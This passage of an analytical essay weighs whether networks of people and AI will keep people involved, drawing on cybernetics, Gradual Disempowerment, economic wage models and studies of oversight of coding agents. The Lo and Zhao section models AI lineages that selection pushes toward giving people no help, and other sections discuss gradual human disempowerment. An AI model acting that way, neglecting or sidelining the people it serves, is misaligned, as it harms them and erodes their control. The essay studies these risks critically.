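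Living without AI is much easier than living without society. Heylighen notes that most people depend entirely on society for food, water, energy and shelter, and that even a birth is now hard to imagine without hospitals and their equipment. Spencer wrote in 1860 that if economic cooperation suddenly stopped, "multitudes would be dead before another week ended". If AI systems come to run the supply of food and power, people will no longer be able to give up AI without giving up society too.

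In biology too, organisms that rely on each other for essential functions typically lose the ability to live apart, according to *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*. People may stay independent for longer because they can teach old skills and store written instructions, but a skill that nobody practises is hard to recover in an emergency.

Heylighen expects few people to leave society because it offers so much, and he cites North Korea and communist Albania as countries that fell behind after cutting themselves off. He also observes that the few rainforest tribes still outside the global system remain so largely because the rest of the world protects their way of life, which means that the freedom to live outside the system can depend on other people's goodwill.

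People can also change what they do, whereas the cells of a body specialise early and cannot reverse this. Heylighen counts this flexibility as an important remaining difference between societies and organisms. A person whose job disappears may be able to learn another. But each person is also easier to replace than a neuron, because other people can learn their job.

### Variety

Heylighen also argues for people's safety on the grounds that a superorganism would do better if its parts were free and different from one another. If this is right, even a system that cared nothing for people would have a reason to keep them as participants, whether or not they had any power.

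The argument rests on the law of requisite variety, named after W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication. The law limits how well any system can keep conditions steady when things go wrong:

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

Suppose 16 different disturbances can affect a system that has 4 possible responses. The law assumes that if the system always responded in the same way, each disturbance would lead to a different outcome. Any one outcome can then result from at most 4 disturbances, one for each response, so the 16 disturbances must lead to at least 16/4 = 4 different outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, the system will fail to deal with at least 12 disturbances. To deal with all 16, it needs at least 16 responses.

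Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives a version in which V, the variety, is the logarithm of these numbers:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses) − K

K stands for buffering, which is anything that absorbs disturbances without an active response, the way thick walls keep out small changes in temperature. In base-2 logarithms, the example without buffering gives 4 − 2 = 2, which again means four outcomes. If a buffer makes the disturbances equivalent in pairs, K is 1 and the minimum falls to two outcomes.

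Heylighen concludes that no central controller has enough responses to manage everything, so it should let the parts decide how to do their work. A hospital that hires a cleaning firm, for example, only has to specify which rooms to clean and to what standard. A related law from Arvid Aulin implies that more capable parts need fewer layers of management above them. Heylighen also concludes that the parts should use different strategies. Even an ant colony finds food more efficiently if some ants stray from the trail. He infers that a superorganism should encourage people to develop freely.

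This is a good argument against a global brain that makes everyone think alike. As an argument for keeping people, it has a serious gap, because Ashby's law only concerns how many different responses there are, not who or what supplies them. Take the 16 disturbances again, with only one acceptable outcome. At first AI systems supply 12 responses and people supply 4 others. Then the AI systems learn the people's responses:

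| What the AI systems have learned | Responses left without people | Disturbances the system would fail to handle |
|---|---|---|
| None of the people's four responses | 12 | At least 4 |
| Three of them | 15 | At least 1 |
| All four | 16 | Possibly none |

In the middle row, people are still worth keeping if the remaining disturbance is serious enough, such as a new disease. They probably aren't worth keeping just to handle a jammed printer.

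A thousand people who would all react in the same way add only one response to the calculation, as do a thousand copies of the same AI system. This suggests a better version of Heylighen's argument, which is that people with different backgrounds may notice problems that many copies of a few AI systems would all miss. How often this happens is an empirical question, and developers could reduce people's advantage by making AI systems more varied. The argument would also justify keeping only a varied selection of people, because billions of people must share many responses.

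Heylighen's own theory of how networks evolve widens the gap. When several suppliers compete to perform a function, the best adapted survive and the others are eliminated. Customers do not care how a product was made, so they may bypass a whole chain of suppliers. Heylighen gives the example of a company that starts getting its news by email and no longer needs the firms that printed and delivered it. Automation is part of the same trend, and he noted in 2007 that it was spreading from physical to intellectual work.

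The hospital example can therefore support the opposite conclusion. A hospital that checks only whether its rooms are clean will let the cleaners choose their own methods, but it has no reason to prefer them to a robot. Heylighen expects new kinds of work to appear as old ones vanish, and this has often happened. But AI systems may be able to do the new work too.

### Feedback from people

The economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research argues that AI systems need people for another reason. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports a November 2025 talk in which he described corporations, democracies and religions as superintelligences that have existed for thousands of years. He sees AI as another way of extending human relationships. When engineers separate digital systems from people, he said, the systems become dangerous because they lack "the feedback to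 maintain homeostasis", or stability, and they are not useful because they are not integrated into production or human participation.

Weyl's example is Kaizen, a postwar Japanese approach to manufacturing. Workers received carefully chosen information about the wider production process, which helped them improve their own part of it. They were full participants because their judgement changed how the factory worked.

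The Soviet economy, which Heylighen discusses, lacked such feedback. Planners issued orders with little regard for their effects and could not work out how many shoes people needed. The resulting inefficiency contributed to the system's collapse, but only after decades in which the public suffered much of the harm.

The weakness in Weyl's argument is that feedback does not always have to come from people. A thermostat can keep an empty house at a steady temperature by measuring only the air. An AI system needs people's feedback if its purpose is to give them what they want. Much of today's economy has that purpose, and Heylighen even says that the goals of the social superorganism emerge from what the public demands. But markets measure demand in money, so someone with no income has almost no effect on prices, while an AI agent with a budget can have a large one.

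People can also supply feedback without having much influence, as the users of a social media feed do. That kind of feedback only requires people to be alive and observed, whereas Kaizen relies on workers to suggest improvements.

Weyl's warning is more convincing as advice to engineers. It is a good reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't prevent anyone from building a system without them, since people often build dangerous and useless things.

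### What an analogy can establish

An argument by analogy infers that two things that share some features probably share another. It is only as strong as the connection between the shared features and the inferred one. Brains and the internet both consist of many linked units, but this structure is not why brains keep their neurons.

Examples from biology are more useful for testing general claims than for predicting what a particular system will do. The death of nearly all Cajal-Retzius neurons refutes the claim that integrated systems always preserve their parts, but it does not prove that a network of people and AI will prune its people. Anyone who predicts either pruning or preservation has to explain why the causes of that outcome would be present in the network.

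As with the examples from biology, much depends on which comparison a writer picks. Spencer remarked that Plato compared society to the human mind and Thomas Hobbes compared it to the human body, and that the two analogies cancelled each other out. His own essay is hard to use in support of premise 2, because one of his four likenesses is that societies and organisms both survive while their parts die and are replaced. The political conclusions vary just as much. Heylighen admits that the idea of a social organism reminds many people of totalitarian states, yet he uses it to argue for freedom.

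The evidence on neurons still gives reason to ask whether people must keep receiving something, such as a wage, to stay in the network, and whether anything else can do what they do. Answering these questions requires studying networks of people and AI systems directly.

Facts about neurons cannot show how people ought to be treated, either. Honeybees expel their drones every autumn, but that does not justify ending support for retired people. Similarly, if brains kept every neuron they ever made, that would not be why it is wrong to discard a person. Spencer's point about feeling does bear on how people ought to be treated, but it does not depend on comparing a society to an organism.

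## Whether networks of people and AI systems keep the people

A developing neuron stays alive by receiving a survival signal from other cells. For most working-age adults, the nearest equivalent is a wage, and employers pay wages because they need the work. Governments also need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. If AI systems could do all this instead, institutions would lose one of their main reasons for looking after people.

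### The argument from dependence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and none of them can run without human labour and thought. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that we underrate the second reason because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without people.

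In the United States, pay for work has stayed at around 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and because the customer has earned some too. If AI systems did most of the work, most of the money would by default no longer go to workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what ordinary people want.

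Governments also depend on people. Many built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers, and even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and used machines to keep order would not depend on people in these ways. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to a rentier state, which gets most of its money from oil or a similar source and so needs less from its citizens.

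All of this can happen without anyone planning it, because a company that keeps people in every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. The effects can also begin before AI is good enough to take over, because students and employers stop investing in skills they expect to become worthless. Government support could replace lost wages, but it would leave people dependent on a government that no longer needed them.

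Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may even get richer while controlling less and less of what happens. They are like the horse at pasture, disconnected but well fed. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and this could end in their removal.

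Rentier states are the closest real example, and they only partly support the argument. Oil money seems to make governments less answerable to their citizens, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Several oil monarchies give their citizens little say but support them generously. These cases therefore make relative disempowerment more believable than absolute disempowerment. Rentier states are also an imperfect test because they still need human soldiers and officials.

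Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback in this story runs only one way, with each loss of influence leading to another and society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička argues that people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, sometimes long before the thing they fear arrives. The paper borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door while people decide whether to walk through it.

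This is a good objection to treating disempowerment as inevitable, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička expects serious social conflict rather than a smooth correction. A strike works when the employer needs the strikers, so people who wait until AI can replace them will have less to bargain with.

### Needing people is not enough

In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine when that would be true.

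The model consists of competing lineages of AI systems, each a family of copies that share the same weights and infrastructure. In every generation (one cycle of training and deployment), a copy can put all its resources into making more copies or use a fraction c of them to serve people. With probability p, a failure hits the whole lineage at once, and its copies then need to be restored. People restore a helpful copy with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. A lineage may also be able to restore itself. Its capacity to do so is h_A, and people's capacity to restore it is h_H.

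Helping people slows a lineage's growth in normal times but works as insurance against a failure. Natural selection favours the mixture with the best long-run growth. If people offer restoration but no other reward, and s is more than one half, the favoured share of helpful copies is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

with a minimum of zero and a maximum of one. The term p/c is the value of the insurance. The next term reflects the restoration that people give to unhelpful copies by mistake, and the last reflects the lineage's ability to restore itself. If p is 0.02 and c is 0.1, the formula gives:

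| People's accuracy (s) | Self-restoration relative to people's (h_A/h_H) | Favoured share of helpful copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 8% |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0% |

In the last row, people's capacity to restore a lineage is still ten times the lineage's own, yet selection favours giving people no help. Dependence protects people only if the lineages that help them do better than those that don't. When help simply makes humanity richer, every lineage benefits, including those that contributed nothing.

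People could improve matters by also rewarding help in normal times. If B is the reward as a fraction of what a copy normally yields, selection favours helping all the time once (2s − 1)B is at least c. With 90 per cent accuracy and the same c, a reward of one-eighth is enough. But somebody has to check which systems deserve the reward, and since everyone gains from the checking, each person has a reason to leave it to others.

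Lo and Zhao also show that selection can favour AI that gives people some help, but less than they need to survive. People have a limited safeguard when AI lineages cannot restore themselves at all, because a shrinking human population then weakens the AI population too. Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, AI therefore never drives the number of people to zero. These results come from a model that assumes unhelpful AI activity harms human population growth, and nobody has estimated the model's main quantities from data. The model is useful because it shows how much has to be added to Butler's argument before it works.

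### Comparative advantage

Economists often answer fears about automation with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The gain comes from each party concentrating on the work for which it gives up the least other output. The principle is sound, but it doesn't determine how much either side earns.

Suppose a machine can make 1,000 designs or 100 shirts in a day, while a person can make 1 design or 2 shirts. To make a shirt, the machine gives up 10 designs and the person gives up only half a design, so the person has the comparative advantage in shirts. If there are enough machines to make both goods, competition pushes prices down to what the machine time costs:

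| | Machine costs £5,000 a day | Machine costs £500 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a shirt | £50 | £5 |
| Price of a design | £5 | £0.50 |
| Person's daily earnings from shirts | £100 | £10 |
| Person's daily earnings from designs | £5 | £0.50 |
| Person's daily cost of living | £30 | £30 |

In both cases the person does best by making shirts. Two shirts can be traded for 20 designs, while a day spent making designs would produce only one. At the lower machine cost, the person still gains from trade but can no longer afford to live on the proceeds. The example assumes that machines make shirts and designs cheaper, but not food and housing.

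Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, explains why that might happen. AGI here means AI that can replace people in every kind of work. Barnett starts from a standard formula for an economy's output,

Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ

where L is labour, K is capital such as buildings and railways, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage is the extra output from one more unit of labour:

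wage = a · A · Lᵃ⁻¹ · Kᵇ

Let a be 0.6 and b be 0.3, with the remaining 0.1 standing for land, whose supply is fixed. If AGI multiplies the amount of labour by 100 and nothing else changes, the wage falls to 16 per cent of its old level. If capital also grows a hundredfold, the wage falls only to 63 per cent, and technology has to become about 1.6 times as productive to restore the old wage.

Barnett thinks technology could well improve fast enough to keep wages up for many years. But innovation must eventually slow as it approaches physical limits, while land and energy remain scarce. A machine that needs fewer resources than a person could then keep working for a wage too low for a person to survive on. Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. The forecast covers only wages, and people could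 also live on dividends, welfare or charity.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about pay. In this model, a worker whose job AI can also do earns the value of the computing power AI would need to do it. Computing power always has other uses, so the wage never falls to zero, and average wages end up higher than before AGI. Much of the disagreement with Barnett is about land and energy. Restrepo assumes that computing resources, which can include the energy to run machines, grow without limit, and in the model nothing else becomes scarce enough to push wages down.

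Even so, the share of income that goes to labour approaches zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains at the higher figure would account for less than one part in 10²⁶ of that total. This is a distant possibility, and the current computer total, which Restrepo puts at 10²¹, is still far below the combined figure for human brains. But if computing did grow that much, people could earn more than ever while contributing almost nothing to the economy as a whole.

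### Work that people might keep

Some jobs might stay with people however capable AI becomes. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Producing energy and advancing science are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and crafts may be supplementary. AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. If one of these tasks were left to people alone, their limited number would limit economic growth.

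Supplementary work may stay human because replacing people isn't worth the computing power. Fortune (2026) reports this as a claim that most human work isn't important enough to automate, but Restrepo writes more cautiously that much of today's work "may never be automated". Under the keep-or-drop rule for components, these workers are kept because replacing them is too expensive, so their pay cannot rise above the cost of the computing power needed to replace them.

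Customers may also want some work done by a person because they value human involvement. *On comparative advantage and AGI* gives sport, entertainment and companionship as examples, but compares these workers to horses, which people still keep for pleasure, though in far smaller numbers than before the car. Nothing guarantees that there will be enough of these jobs or that they will pay well.

Restrepo doubts that work valued for its human touch is as secure as it seems. A patient might prefer an AI therapist that never tires and is always available. There is some evidence that AI can fill social roles. *An AI Theory of Mind Can Enhance Our Collective Intelligence* (Harré, Drysdale and Ruiz-Serra, 2025) describes Cicero, an AI system that beat expert players at Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. The other players negotiated with it without realising that it was not human.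 Harré and colleagues expect AI that understands people's beliefs and wishes well to improve groups rather than replace the people in them. Still, a preference for people protects workers only if customers can tell them from AI, as football fans can but users of an online help desk often cannot.

The most encouraging evidence is historical. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* points out that new tasks for people seem to have appeared faster than machines have taken over old ones. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into work that needed broader thinking. For example, someone using a calculator still had to know which sums to do. If AI can do the broader thinking as well, the historical pattern is a weaker guide.

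### Human experience as a resource

In *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, Morris (2025) argues that an advanced AI would have a selfish reason to protect people. Morris calls human consciousness an "exploitable yet non-appropriable resource", meaning an AI could benefit from it but not take it over.

The argument starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. A scientist, Mary, knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black and white room. When she leaves and sees a blue sky, she seems to learn something new. Morris infers that experience provides a kind of knowledge available only to whoever has the experience. An AI might have experiences of its own, but it could never check whether they gave it the same insights as people's experiences give them. It could not tell what it would lose by eliminating people, and the loss would be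 permanent, so it would be rational to keep them. Morris adds that people would need to stay autonomous, because coercion would damage the variety of experience that made them worth keeping.

This argument works only if the AI cares a great deal about knowledge and very little about the resources needed to preserve its source. The argument also applies equally to bats and beetles, since nobody can check what it is like to be one, yet this rarely stops people from clearing a forest. And if no outsider can measure what human experience adds, a company or an AI system that ignored it would see no drop in its results, so competition would give it no reason to change.

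In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) similarly suggests that people could increase their value to a future AI by becoming better and living more fully. But both arguments depend on AI systems having particular interests, and nobody has shown that they will. Even a system with those interests could satisfy them by preserving a modest number of varied people. Those people might live freely, like an uncontacted tribe on protected land, but have no effect on anything outside it.

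### Law and ownership

People could also live on what they own. If nearly all income goes to the owners of computing power, as in Restrepo's model, a person who owns shares in computing power would do well without working. Someone with no savings would depend on tax-funded benefits.

Ownership has a mixed record of preserving influence. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, discussed two examples in an interview with Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, but most of the new wealth went to other people. English kings once had nearly absolute power but later became figureheads.

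These examples are more reassuring about survival than about influence. Many aristocratic families kept their houses, and the monarchs kept their palaces, but their country's courts kept enforcing their rights. Russian landowners lost their estates within months of the 1917 revolution, and some lost their lives. Property rights protect people only to the extent that courts and police are willing to defend them, which is one reason Kulveit and colleagues worry about states that no longer need their citizens.

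Wide ownership of AI companies would help, especially if people acquired it while they still had the votes to demand it. Ownership by itself would not make them participants, because a small shareholder in a large fund receives a dividend but has almost no say in decisions.

### Lost tasks

How far this has already happened depends on what is being lost, and the evidence is best for individual tasks. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Pairs outperformed their better member when that was the person, but not when it was the AI, where they did worse. They also did relatively well at creating things and badly at making decisions.

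The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so the AI systems in them are now very old. But if the pattern still holds, adding a person to a decision becomes harder to justify as AI improves.

In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft AI reports a study in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians tried to diagnose simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, while the physicians, who could consult reference materials, were right 36 per cent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

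Suppose a physician checks the system's answers to 100 of the hard cases, and 83 of the answers are right. If the physician overrules one in ten of the right answers, about eight correct diagnoses are lost, and the physician has to correct about half of the 17 wrong answers to make up for them. That would be difficult for someone who would get most of these cases wrong alone. The figures compare the system with physicians but do not measure how well they would do together. Simulated cases also leave out much of a doctor's work, such as examining a frightened patient.

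AI has taken over some of scientists' tasks while others have piled up. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said that it had shrunk. These answers are the scientists' own estimates, but they suggest that testing and checking become the bottleneck as AI makes other stages of research easier. This makes the people who run experiments more valuable for now, but laboratories also have the most to gain from automating the work that holds them up.

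People can no longer count on being needed to come up with ideas either. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small AI models, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents could measure these failures, so they could try something, see the score and try again.

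People did better at judging research for which no such score exists. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked AI models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had already labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the best model beat guessing by only about nine pairs, which could partly be luck. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. So general progress in AI does not yet seem to be closing this gap. However, the experts' labels are opinions, and agreeing with them isn't the same as being right about which research will succeed.

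### Lost jobs

A person can lose many tasks without losing the job. Two studies from 2025 reached different results on whether AI has affected employment. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other workers. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours.

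The Danish and American studies may both be right, because the Danish one mostly covers people who already had jobs, while the American one suggests that companies were hiring fewer beginners. That pattern would resemble selection in the developing brain, where the newest neurons are the most vulnerable, but the cause is different. Employers can stop hiring without dismissing anyone, and experienced workers may know things that a beginner and an AI system do not. Both studies predate the strongest AI agents of 2026, so they are a poor guide to how many jobs have been lost since.

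Engineers already remove AI agents from teams to save money. Many systems have several AI agents discuss a problem over a few rounds, and every message uses computing power. *AgentDropout* (2025) describes a method that finds and leaves out the agents and messages that contribute least in each round. Compared with the best earlier methods, it cut the text that the agents read by 21.6 per cent and the text they wrote by 18.4 per cent, and the teams' scores rose slightly.

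This is almost exactly the keep-or-drop rule. The slightly better scores also suggest that some of the agents were making the results worse. All the agents were language models, so the experiments don't show that anyone would treat a human colleague this way. But a person in such a team would read and reply far more slowly than the agents, and a method that scored members only on results and cost would probably drop the person early.

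### Lost influence

Influence is harder to measure than employment. One of Schneider's dynamical nodes can be connected to a network without influencing it, so how often people intervene while an AI agent is working for them is a better sign of influence than connection.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how users oversee Claude Code, an agent that writes software. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

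Someone who stops approving every step and intervenes when something looks wrong may have as much influence as before, and more time, so the first pair of figures doesn't show that people are simply giving up control. But an interruption rate doesn't measure whether the person understood the work well enough to interrupt at the right moment. If agents do more in each turn, the share of the work that anyone has looked at can also fall while the rate stays steady. These users are mostly programmers, who can usually read what the agent has written, and people in other jobs may find it harder to check.

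There is little evidence about society as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, how much money these systems spend without supervision, and the share of popular culture that comes from AI. Figures like these would test their argument much more directly than employment data. Companies and ministries could routinely accept whatever their AI systems recommended even in a country with full employment, and angry voters could still change the government during mass unemployment.

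### Lost lives

None of the studies of tasks, employment or agents measured whether people live or die after AI replaces them. The experiments on teams can show that a diagnosis improves without the physician, but they remove the physician only from the task.

The case for expecting deaths therefore rests on predictions about a much later stage, in which AI-run businesses compete with people for land, energy and food, and governments have neither the means nor the will to intervene. Barnett's wage forecast could come true without anyone starving if other income reached the people who needed it. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that by then those people might have lost the power to secure that income.
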